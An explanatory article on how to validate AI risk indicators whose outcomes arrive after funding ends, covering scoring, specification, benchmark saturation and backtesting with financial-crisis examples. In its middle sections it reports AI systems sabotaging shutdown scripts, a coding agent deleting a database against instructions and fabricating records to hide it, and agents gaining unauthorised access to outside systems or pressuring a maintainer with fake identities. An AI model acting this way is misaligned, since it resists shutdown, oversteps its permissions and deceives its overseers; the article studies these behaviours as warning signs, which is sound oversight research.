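# Validating AI Risk Indicators Whose Lead Time Exceeds the Funding Cycle

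## Why the outcome arrives after the grant has ended

An AI risk indicator is something researchers measure now because they believe it helps predict a later harm. Candidates include the share of laboratory trials in which an AI system disables its own shutdown script, and the date by which a panel of experts expects machines to match human workers. Funders pay for such measurements because early warning leaves time to act. But the earlier the warning, the longer it takes to learn whether it was right, and a research grant may well end first.

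The *target outcome* is the harmful event or state being warned of, and the *lead time* is the interval between the warning and that outcome. A forecast reaches *resolution* when someone can mark it right or wrong. A forecast that an event will happen within five years can be marked right as soon as the event happens, even in the second month, but it cannot be marked wrong until the five years are up. A *conditional forecast* predicts what will follow if a stated condition occurs, so it never resolves if the condition never occurs. The *funding cycle* is the period after which a funder decides whether to renew, usually one to five years.

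### Scoring a set of warnings

A single probability is hard to score. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in five when such an event occurs. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, therefore recommends scoring a set of forecasts against what followed. The table below lists eight invented companies, each with a forecast probability that it will suffer a serious AI incident within five years. The forecaster flags every company at 30% or more.

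| Company | Forecast probability | Flagged | Incident followed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | yes | yes | 0.09 |
| B | 50% | yes | no | 0.25 |
| C | 30% | yes | no | 0.09 |
| D | 20% | no | yes | 0.64 |
| E | 10% | no | no | 0.01 |
| F | 10% | no | no | 0.01 |
| G | 5% | no | no | 0.0025 |
| H | 5% | no | no | 0.0025 |

Two of the eight companies had an incident, so the *base rate* is 25%. The *true positive rate* is the share of real events that the forecaster flagged, which is one of two, or 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-events that the forecaster flagged, which is two of six, or 33%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a forecaster who flags every company gets a perfect true positive rate.

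Unlike both rates, the *AUC* (area under the curve) does not depend on where the forecaster puts the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event case ranks above a randomly chosen non-event case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The table has twelve such pairs. Company A ranks above all six companies that had no incident and company D ranks above four of them, so the AUC is 10 out of 12, or 0.83. Halving every probability would not change the AUC, because only the order counts.

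*Calibration* is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. The three flagged companies had an average forecast of 50%, and one of them had an incident. The other five averaged 10%, and one of them also had an incident. The forecasts look too high for the flagged companies and too low for the others, but eight cases are too few to support that conclusion.

The *Brier score* takes its name from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), a paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an event coded 1 and a non-event 0:

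Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The squared errors in the table average 0.137, and lower is better. To show that it adds anything, an indicator must beat a *simple baseline*, which is a no-change or trend-extrapolation forecast. For yes-or-no events, the usual equivalent is to forecast the base rate for every case. Here that means giving each company 25%, which produces a Brier score of 0.188, so the invented forecaster did better than the baseline.

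The indicator's measured performance depends heavily on whether one company happened to have an incident. If company D had avoided its incident, the true positive rate would have risen from 50% to 100% and the AUC from 0.83 to 1.

### How long the wait is

Suppose a project with a three-year grant issues a new set of five-year forecasts, called a cohort, at the start of each year. The first cohort resolves at the end of year five. When the grant comes up for renewal at the end of year three, the project has issued three cohorts and none has resolved.

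If the funder renews the grant for another three years before seeing any outcomes, two cohorts will have resolved by the end of year six, and six by the end of year ten. (For yearly issues and a window of W years, the number resolved after T years is T − W + 1, once T has reached W.) These six cohorts overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent trials would. Each shares four of its five years with the next, and an event in year five counts in five of the six. Only the first and the sixth have no year in common, so the evidence after ten years is closer to two independent trials than to six.

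By year three, some events will have occurred, and a funder can check whether the forecaster flagged them. The funder can't yet tell which flags are false alarms, because every flagged case without an event still has time to have one. Scoring this early therefore favors forecasters who flag many cases.

Rarity makes the wait longer. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), in *Genocide Forecasting*, put the onset of genocide or politicide (mass killing of a political group) at about 0.5% of country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year. Their forecasts cover 142 countries. Over a five-year window the expected number of events is

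142 × 5 × 0.005 ≈ 3.6

and that is only an average. If onsets strike independently at a constant rate, there is roughly a 31% chance of two or fewer in the window, and about a 3% chance of none. With four events, the true positive rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and an indicator that catches half of all events in the long run will catch four out of four about one time in sixteen. Longer records help slowly. Slides that the Australian Institute of International Affairs published, AIIA's *Genocide Forecasting* (2016), count 11 onsets in 2,084 country-years between 1988 and 2003, which is sixteen years of history for eleven events.

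Forecasts of more common events are much easier to test. According to Goldsmith and Butcher, civil wars begin in 1.8% of country-years, and coups, including failed ones, occur in 6.2%. At those rates, the same 142 countries would have about 13 new civil wars or 44 coups over the same five years.

Rarity also distorts the scores. A forecaster who gave every country a zero chance of genocide every year would have a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.005 but no skill. *Forecast verification* warns of this problem, which is the main reason to report a score next to a baseline.

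Recording the outcome adds further delay. According to Goldsmith and Butcher, the main dataset of genocide onsets, from a research group called the Political Instability Task Force, still ended at 2014 until the middle of 2017. A forecaster whose forecast window closed at the end of 2015 therefore had to wait about a year and a half for official data to check the forecast.

Indicators of AI catastrophe are even harder to validate. There is only one world, so five years provide five observations, compared with 710 for the 142 countries. Even if the annual probability were 5%, the expected number of catastrophes in five years would be only 0.25. There are also no past cases, so the true positive rate, which divides by the number of real events, is undefined, as is the AUC. The false positive rate can be calculated, but an indicator that never raises a flag would get a perfect score on it.

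The target outcome has no settled definition. Much of the work on warning signs concerns "loss of control", and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, an American think tank), defines it as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. The paper also quotes a 2025 U.S. Senate bill whose definition includes an AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction. Read literally, that clause covers something that has already happened many times, while loss of control in IST's sense has never happened.

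### The indicators on offer, and what they are known to precede

Proposed AI risk indicators draw on capability measures, observed model behaviour, incidents and expert forecasts. For all of them, there is evidence that the thing measured is real, but much less evidence that it comes before the target outcome with a usable lead time.

Capability measures record what AI systems can do, commonly as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) objected that the projects tracking such progress made no systematic attempt to work out which measures matter most for what comes later. They proposed that experts list the milestones on the way to some transformative event, then draw a causal graph in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on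 the first allows progress on the second. The "canaries", named after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air, are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level machine intelligence. From interviews in which 25 experts named the main limits of current methods, they identified three canaries: representations that keep concepts separate and let them be recombined, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen. They drew the map's arrows themselves, without the expert group that the method calls for, and described the map as far from definitive. They supported the general idea with precedents picked in hindsight, such as the training techniques that came before the fast progress in image recognition and translation. They acknowledged that only a trial that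 tracks the predictions as research advances could settle how accurate they are. They also acknowledged that in some cases passing a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the milestones behind it, which would leave little or no lead time.

Part of that trial is probably possible now. The map placed mathematical reasoning downstream of the first canary, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe frontier models (the most capable ones) as already tackling mathematical reasoning and research problems. Checking whether the canary was reached first would require an agreed way to measure it.

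The IST paper is about observed model behaviour. It borrows a method called indications and warning from Cold War intelligence work, in which an analyst decides in advance which developments would precede an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watches for them. Here an "indicator" is the behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has occurred. The paper does not take the further step of defining a measured quantity, such as the rate at which indications turn up. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Goal misgeneralisation means competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right, and ignored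 the coin when researchers moved it.

There is good evidence that these behaviours occur. In one experiment in the paper, Palisade Research gave models a task and then had a script begin to shut down their environment. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the shutdown, so the result depends partly on how the tester words the instructions. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also treats deception in advanced models as a warning sign.

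The step from "this occurs" to "this comes before loss of control" rests on judgment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues built their list from four closed-door expert discussions, follow-up interviews and two tabletop exercises, and they acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". The paper nevertheless holds that a 2025 incident "proves" that minor incidents can reveal patterns that forecast more serious failures. In that incident, a coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions and then fabricated thousands of user records to hide it. The operators contained the incident and no larger failure followed, so this single case cannot show that minor incidents forecast more serious ones.

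Incidents happen in real systems, so they are closer to the target outcome than laboratory behaviour is. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assessed three sets of incidents. OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during cyber testing, including one in which an agent used fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

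The Anthropic review is the most useful of these for anyone building an indicator, because it reports the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a later review could show whether that rate has risen, provided it kept the test conditions the same. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that all the incidents shared the same enabling conditions: some safety classifiers switched off, no real-time monitoring, and a route to the internet. A change in any of these could change the count even if the models stayed the same.

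IST rated the incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised). Level 2 requires isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on the same indicator. The February paper already described both, although it did not assign a current level. The new rating is therefore weak evidence that risk rose in between. The scale also includes no estimate of how often Level 2 leads to Level 3, or how soon.

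Expert forecasts can at least be scored eventually, because they come as dates and probabilities. Cremer and Whittlestone criticized the surveys available in 2021 for asking ambiguous questions, defining expertise too narrowly, and relying on respondents with no training in quantitative forecasting. The experts also disagreed widely about when crucial capabilities would arrive, and a survey cannot show which of them is right. For long-range questions, that becomes clear only once the questions resolve, and few have.

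### What can stand in for the outcome

A *backtest* runs the indicator on past data, using only the information that existed at each date. An *intermediate proxy* is an earlier, measurable outcome used in place of the target outcome. A *nested short-horizon check* is a forecast that resolves within the funding cycle and follows from the same model or causal claim as the long-range warning. An *internal test* examines the indicator itself and needs no outcome. For example, two teams can measure the same system and compare their readings.

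## Writing the indicator down so that it can fail

A claim such as "AI agents are taking over AI research, and that could get out of hand" fits almost any future, so no test can count against it. Before testing an indicator, its builder has to write a specification narrow enough that some results would contradict it.

The builder starts with the target outcome, because a builder who starts with an easily collected number may be tempted to search for a danger to attach to it. The builder then sets the *threshold*, the indicator reading that counts as a warning, and the *lead-time window*, the earliest and latest dates after a warning at which the outcome would count as a hit. Next, the builder names the data source and writes a *resolution rule* stating who decides, on what date, from which records, and what happens if the records are missing. The builder also names the simple baseline to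 beat and writes out the causal chain, a list of the steps by which a rise in the indicator is supposed to lead to the outcome.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check wording like this with a *clairvoyance test*. They imagine someone who knows every future fact but cannot guess what the author meant. The wording passes if that person could answer the question without asking what it means.

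OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal, and defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Even a clairvoyant would have to ask how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. The amount of help matters because more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also judged the result itself. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would make a poor target outcome for the same reasons.

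### A worked example

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which measures the share of research tasks that its coding agents complete without human help. This measure is easier to define precisely. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

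These figures describe work at one company. They become a risk indicator only when someone states what they are supposed to precede. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one candidate in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Such an acceleration would not be a harm in itself, but METR thinks the effects on national security and society could be enormous.

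"Years into months" fails the clairvoyance test until someone chooses a measure of progress. One option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Capabilities estimated with this method have risen in a roughly straight line, so a year of progress corresponds to about the same number of points each time. The specification below uses this index, with illustrative thresholds, dates and probabilities.

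| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target outcome | Within some six-month period, the top score on the index rises by as much as it would in three years at its average 2025–26 rate |
| Threshold | OpenAI's agents complete at least 80% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in a published monthly figure |
| Lead-time window | The six-month period ends more than 12 and at most 60 months after the warning |
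| Data source | OpenAI's published figures for the indicator, and Epoch AI's published index for the outcome |
| Resolution rule | A named scorer outside both organisations decides within 30 days of the window's end; if OpenAI publishes no figure for a year, the indicator lapses and the scorer records that |
| Forecast | 40% chance of the outcome after a warning |
| Simple baseline | 15% chance, from the index's own past trend |

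Three years of progress in six months is six times the reference rate. A threshold of twice the rate would be too low, because progress may already have reached about that rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark results were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

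If the completion share kept rising by 3.3 points a month, as it did from March to October, it would reach 80% around August 2027. The window would then run from August 2028 to August 2032, and a three-year grant that began in January 2027 would end inside it.

Two results would count against the indicator. If the share passes 80% and the window closes without the outcome, the warning was a false alarm. If the outcome arrives while the share is still below 80%, or within 12 months of the warning, the indicator missed it. How heavily each result counts depends on the forecast probabilities. After a warning, the 40% forecast would have a squared error of 0.36 if the outcome occurred, against 0.72 for the baseline, and 0.16 if it did not, against 0.02 for the baseline.

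The baseline needs as much care as the indicator. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, fitted several curves to past capability data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. A hyperbola keeps getting steeper, so it might predict the target outcome without any information about research agents. If so, the completion share is useful only if it predicts the outcome better than that curve does. The specification also has to include the reference rate as a number, because otherwise the choice of years used to calculate it would change what counts as three years of progress.

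### The causal chain, link by link

A rise in the completion share can warn of runaway progress only if it reflects improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and such a change could have a large effect on the share. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests equally between these two tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If they moved to three monitoring requests for every coding request, it would rise to 65.5% with no change in the agents.

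A specification can deal with changing delegation by fixing the weight of each task type at the start, or by fixing the task itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Fixing the task removes the delegation problem, but a result from one task is weak evidence about the rest of research.

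The words "complete" and "unaided" also need definitions. In its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Another company's figure can't fill a gap in the series either. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but according to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by working time.

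The next link is that better agents speed up research as a whole. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its task measures, because work that agents cannot do takes up more of researchers' time and becomes the bottleneck. Judgment may be one such bottleneck. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This link would fail if the completion share kept rising while the time from idea to finished result stayed the same.

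Faster research must also produce faster gains in capability. The best evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the 1.9-fold acceleration. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence that it considered most useful, because Anthropic had it redacted. The last link is the least certain. Each generation of models would have to speed up work on the next enough to keep the rate climbing. A single jump to twice the old rate, followed by several years at that level, would count against this link.

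### When the test wears out before the outcome arrives

A benchmark can stop being useful long before a five-year window closes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The rise took 22 months, less than the length of a three-year grant, though part of it may come from a change in conditions, because Fable 5.2 could also use tools. The test's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond, but Claude Opus 5.5 already scores 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

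Thresholds near the top of a scale are especially fragile. METR pointed out in a January 2026 note that if faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, no model will appear to reach 99% reliability. Tests can also run out of hard questions. The tasks behind METR's original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones, according to its February 2026 progress report. Nine months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measuring these capabilities was becoming more difficult.

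The specification should therefore plan for a replacement. During an *overlap period*, the builder runs the old and new versions on the same models. *Splicing* then uses those paired results to put both versions on one scale. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Adding 30 points to every new score looks natural, but a later model that scored 80% on the new test would then get 110% on the old scale. It is better to work with log-odds:

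log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of questions the model gets right. The first model's log-odds are 1.39 on the old test and 0 on the new one, so the new test is harder by 1.39. The later model's log-odds on the new test are 1.39. Adding the difference gives 2.77, which corresponds to 94% on the old test.

A real splice needs many models, since a single pair of scores cannot show whether the difference between the tests is the same for all of them. If the difference varies widely, the two tests probably measure different skills, and the new test should start a new indicator with its own date. The builder should decide in advance what triggers the overlap (a top score of 60%, say), how long it lasts and how much variation is acceptable. Errors also accumulate with each splice. If they are independent and equal in size, four splices produce twice the typical error of one. The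 same procedure would suit OpenAI's completion share. OpenAI used an updated methodology for the November comparison, and a builder who relied on the series would want several months scored under both methods.

A test can also become less useful when evaluators cannot afford its hardest tasks. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In METR's data, a task that took people twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run. Bova cut the hardest tasks whenever the budget fell short, then checked how quickly two methods detected that a system had passed a horizon of about 12 days.

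A weighted score, in which harder tasks earn more points, passed its threshold late, and in many runs not at all, because removing the hardest tasks also removes the points a system needs to reach the threshold. The other method fits a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths and reads the horizon off the curve. It showed no such delay, and Bova recommends it. But the simulated systems' success rates followed a logistic curve of fixed slope, so the simulation favoured the method that assumes such a curve. In the real data, the slopes varied considerably.

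*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that assumes every tenfold increase is equally difficult can mislead evaluators who use it to extrapolate beyond the tasks they ran.

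Bova also assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, whereas Newsroom America gives four months. At constant prices, keeping the test hard enough for the best systems would multiply the cost of each task by about eight every year at the four-month rate, compared with about 3.3 at Bova's. If a funder approves a flat budget for such an indicator, the test may become too easy to measure the best systems partway through the grant.

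A threshold on the rate of growth may be safer than one on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of four months, that would move the date of a warning based on the level almost five months earlier or later.

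### When people act on the warning

If a warning leads people to prevent the outcome, it will look like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster issues ten warnings, each for an outcome with a 40% chance of happening if nobody responds, and responses halve the risk in five cases. The expected number of events is then three rather than four, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears too alarmist. It is just as serious a problem if forecasters can credit every missing event to a successful response, because then no outcome could show that they were wrong.

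Part of the remedy is to log responses as they happen: who acted, when, which causal link the action was meant to break, and what it measurably changed. OpenAI's September post shows why the measurement matters. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on the model. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose and made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total hardly changed. A log that recorded only "OpenAI restricted Astra" would suggest that AI research slowed much more than the figures support.

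The specification can also contain two conditional forecasts, such as a 40% chance of the outcome if no major response occurs and 15% if one does. The definition of "major response" must also pass the clairvoyance test. For example, the term could mean that at least two leading laboratories cut their total training compute by half for six months. If that happens, the scorer marks the 15% forecast and leaves the 40% forecast unresolved.

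This stops a forecaster from inventing excuses later, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the response. Comparing cases with and without responses can also mislead, because people tend to respond when the danger looks greatest. A worldwide outcome may have no second case to compare it with. Climate scientists can rerun a projection with the emissions that occurred, but nobody has a comparably well-tested model of how AI research responds to restrictions. The earlier links are easier to test after a response, since restricting Astra would not stop anyone from checking whether agents had improved on a fixed set of tasks.

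### Freezing the specification

Once the text is complete, the builder freezes it and deposits it with a public registry that records the date and keeps every version. The deposit should include the scoring code, the readings so far and the splicing rules, and the registry should outlast the grant. If parts are too sensitive to publish, the builder can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that contains them. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

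A builder who finds a mistake in a frozen indicator can deposit a corrected version with its own date, but the scorer keeps scoring the old one. Otherwise the builder could raise the threshold just before a false alarm, or extend the window just before it closed.

A proposal for "key world indicators" would have governments and researchers track a short public list of measures of the state of the world for many years, using fixed definitions, much as companies track key performance indicators. OpenAI has similarly proposed that AI laboratories publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. But OpenAI gave no date for its next update, and its measure is not comparable with Anthropic's, so agreed definitions and a publication schedule would be an improvement.

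A shared list would also spread the cost of overlap periods and leave a longer history for later backtests, although people are more likely to game measures that get more attention. But a published series only provides data. A completion share of 46% can be judged a false alarm only if someone has already deposited a claim about what will follow it and by when.

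## Backtesting on historical data

A frozen specification earns its first score only when its window closes. A backtest gives a score now, because it applies the same rules to dates whose outcomes people already know. The builder takes the place of a forecaster in the past and works through six steps:

1. Choose a past date, called the *forecast origin*.
2. Collect the data as they stood on that date, including errors that someone corrected later.
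3. Fit the indicator to those data, which means setting its threshold, its weights and anything else that can be adjusted.
4. Make a forecast for a fixed lead time.
5. Score the forecast against what happened, and score the simple baseline on the same case.
6. Move the origin forward and start again.

Long lead times limit the data a backtest can use for fitting. With a five-year window, a forecaster in 2015 knew the full results only of warnings from 2010 or earlier, so a backtest with a 2015 origin has to ignore how later warnings turned out. Long windows also leave few separate trials. A 30-year record with the first ten years set aside for fitting has room for only four non-overlapping five-year windows.

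METR's time horizons make a small example. In August 2025 the best model METR had measured was GPT-5, which completed tasks of 138 minutes about half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had found that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, so the forecast for six months later was

138 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 250 minutes

or 4.2 hours. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The trend forecast was too low by a factor of 2.9, and a no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 5.2. The trend beat the baseline and still missed badly, though a single trial is little evidence about either.

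### What inflates the score

Researchers typically test warning systems on the latest revised data, according to *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019). Using revised data can change the result, as it does for the GPT-5 forecast. In January 2026, METR changed its set of test tasks and raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes (METR, 2026). Starting from 214 minutes, the same calculation gives 6.5 hours, which is inside the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours). The original forecast was outside it. A forecaster in August 2025 could not have used the revised estimate.

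The same revision cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A builder can still run the test on the figures forecasters had at the time only because METR released the data from before and after the revision.

Boonman and colleagues measured the problem in finance. A *currency crisis* is a sudden large fall in a currency, or heavy pressure on it that drains a country's reserves or forces interest rates up. They fitted a logit model, which combines many economic measures into one probability, to 15 emerging economies over 1991–2010, and then tested it on 2011–2017. The model was supposed to flag the four quarters before each crisis. With a cut-off of 25%, it did as follows:

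| Test | Pre-crisis quarters missed | Calm quarters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2010, the data used for fitting | 7 of 128 (5%) | 74 of 885 (8%) |
| 2011–2017, data as revised by October 2018 | 8 of 35 (23%) | 35 of 361 (10%) |
| 2011–2017, forecasts of the same measures available at the time | 12 of 35 (34%) | 32 of 361 (9%) |

Most of the misses did not appear when the model was scored on the data used to fit it. Replacing revised data with what a forecaster could have had at the time added four missed quarters, the length of the run-up to one crisis. Boonman and colleagues found that, at every cut-off they tried, the model identified Venezuela's 2013 crisis with the revised data but not with the earlier forecasts, so that one case may account for much of the gap.

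The last row is also an inexact measure of the effect of revisions. It uses forecasts of economic measures, which are probably less accurate than the first official figures would have been. But two inputs still came from the revised data because no forecasts of them existed, so a test on first releases could come out better or worse.

The other common way to inflate a score is to tune the indicator on the test period. Boonman and colleagues tried four cut-offs, and 25% gave the lowest sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate on the 1991–2010 data. With that cut-off, the sum in the last row of the table is 43%. A cut-off of 15% would have lowered it to 34%, but a forecaster in 2010 had no reason to choose 15%. Someone who tried all four on the test period and reported the best would have reduced the error by a fifth without improving the model.

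With few events, such a search can make even a worthless indicator look perfect. Suppose a builder tries 20 indicators that each flag half of all cases at random, and the record contains five crises. Any one of them has a 1 in 32 chance of catching all five. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (31/32)^20 ≈ 47%

Developers can guard against overfitting by holding out the most recent historical data, testing the indicator on it only once, and reporting how many earlier versions they tried. This offers less protection when they already know what happened in the held-out period. Anyone designing an indicator of banking crises today knows about 2008, and that knowledge can influence the design even if the 2008 data is held out.

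### Financial crises

Finance probably has the longest record of backtesting warnings given a year or more in advance. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed the *signals approach* in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. It follows several monthly measures, such as exports and the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend. Each measure has its own threshold, and crossing it counts as a warning that a currency crisis may come within 24 months.

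To choose thresholds, they used the *noise-to-signal ratio*:

noise-to-signal = false positive rate / true positive rate

A lower ratio is better. A measure with a ratio of 1 flags calm periods as often as it flags the run-up to a crisis, so it has no predictive value.

Boonman and colleagues also tested this approach, using quarterly data and a one-year window. Their best single measure over 1991–2010 was the change in external debt relative to GDP. It flagged 49% of calm quarters and 77% of pre-crisis ones, a ratio of 0.63. A flag raised the chance of a crisis within a year from 13% to 19%, which is informative but gives little basis for action. In 2011–2017, the same measure flagged every pre-crisis quarter but also 61% of calm ones. Inflation also flagged every pre-crisis quarter in that period, along with 96% of calm ones.

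Combining the measures helped a lot. In the strictest test of the logit model, 23 of the 55 quarters it flagged (42%) came before a crisis, against a base rate of 9%. The model missed a third of the danger periods but would still have been useful to a finance ministry.

The 1997 Asian crisis provided a test of these methods that their inventors could not have tuned them for. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) assessed how useful three models proposed before 1997 would have been in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, the signals approach, was somewhat informative but not reliable. Plausible changes improved it, but Berg and Pattillo made them knowing which countries had been hit, so the improved version still needed to be tested on another crisis. Edison extended the signals approach in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and similarly found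 that it predicted some of the 1997–98 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses.

The global crisis of 2008 was another such test. Frankel and Saravelos, cited by Boonman and colleagues, found that the indicators most prominent in earlier reviews were not statistically significant in that crisis. Civil-war forecasting has a similar gap between backtest and later performance. One likely reason is that the next crisis has different causes. The logit model missed the 2015 currency crises in Brazil and Malaysia on either kind of data, and Boonman and colleagues attribute this to conditions unlike those before earlier crises, including political scandals and dependence on commodities.

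The best-known warning sign of a banking crisis is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend. A large gap means borrowing has grown unusually fast compared with the economy. A backtest has to calculate the trend at each date from earlier data only, because a trend fitted to the whole record already reflects the crash.

Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, objected that researchers usually judged such indicators on statistical criteria alone. A central bank also needs a warning early enough to act on, and one that does not switch on and off from quarter to quarter. By these standards, the credit-to-GDP gap did best at longer lead times, and the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes to interest and repayments, did best at shorter ones. Both requirements could apply unchanged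 to AI indicators. Even an indicator with a high AUC is no use to a government that needs two years to pass a law if its clearest signal comes three months before the outcome.

In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann later found that household debt and cross-border debt are also useful indicators, and that in the more recent part of their record both do about as well as total credit. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Recent decades resemble the future more closely than the 1980s do, but events in those decades led economists to look at household debt in the first place, which makes them a weaker test of it.

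### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Financial data include the calm years, but researchers in many other fields start from a disaster and look backwards for signs of it. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed how this can go wrong.

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to confuse the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 lakes collapse ecologically, and a warning sign appears before 16 of those collapses. A study of only the 20 collapsed lakes would find that the sign preceded 80% of the collapses. But if the sign also appeared in 300 of the 980 healthy lakes, only 16 of its 316 appearances, or 5%, came before a collapse. Calculating that 5% requires data on the healthy lakes too.

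Boettiger and Hastings found another problem, which would remain even if a researcher knew how often the warning sign appears in healthy systems. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point, ran them until some collapsed by chance, and analysed only those that collapsed. Common warning statistics gave false alarms more often in this group than they should have.

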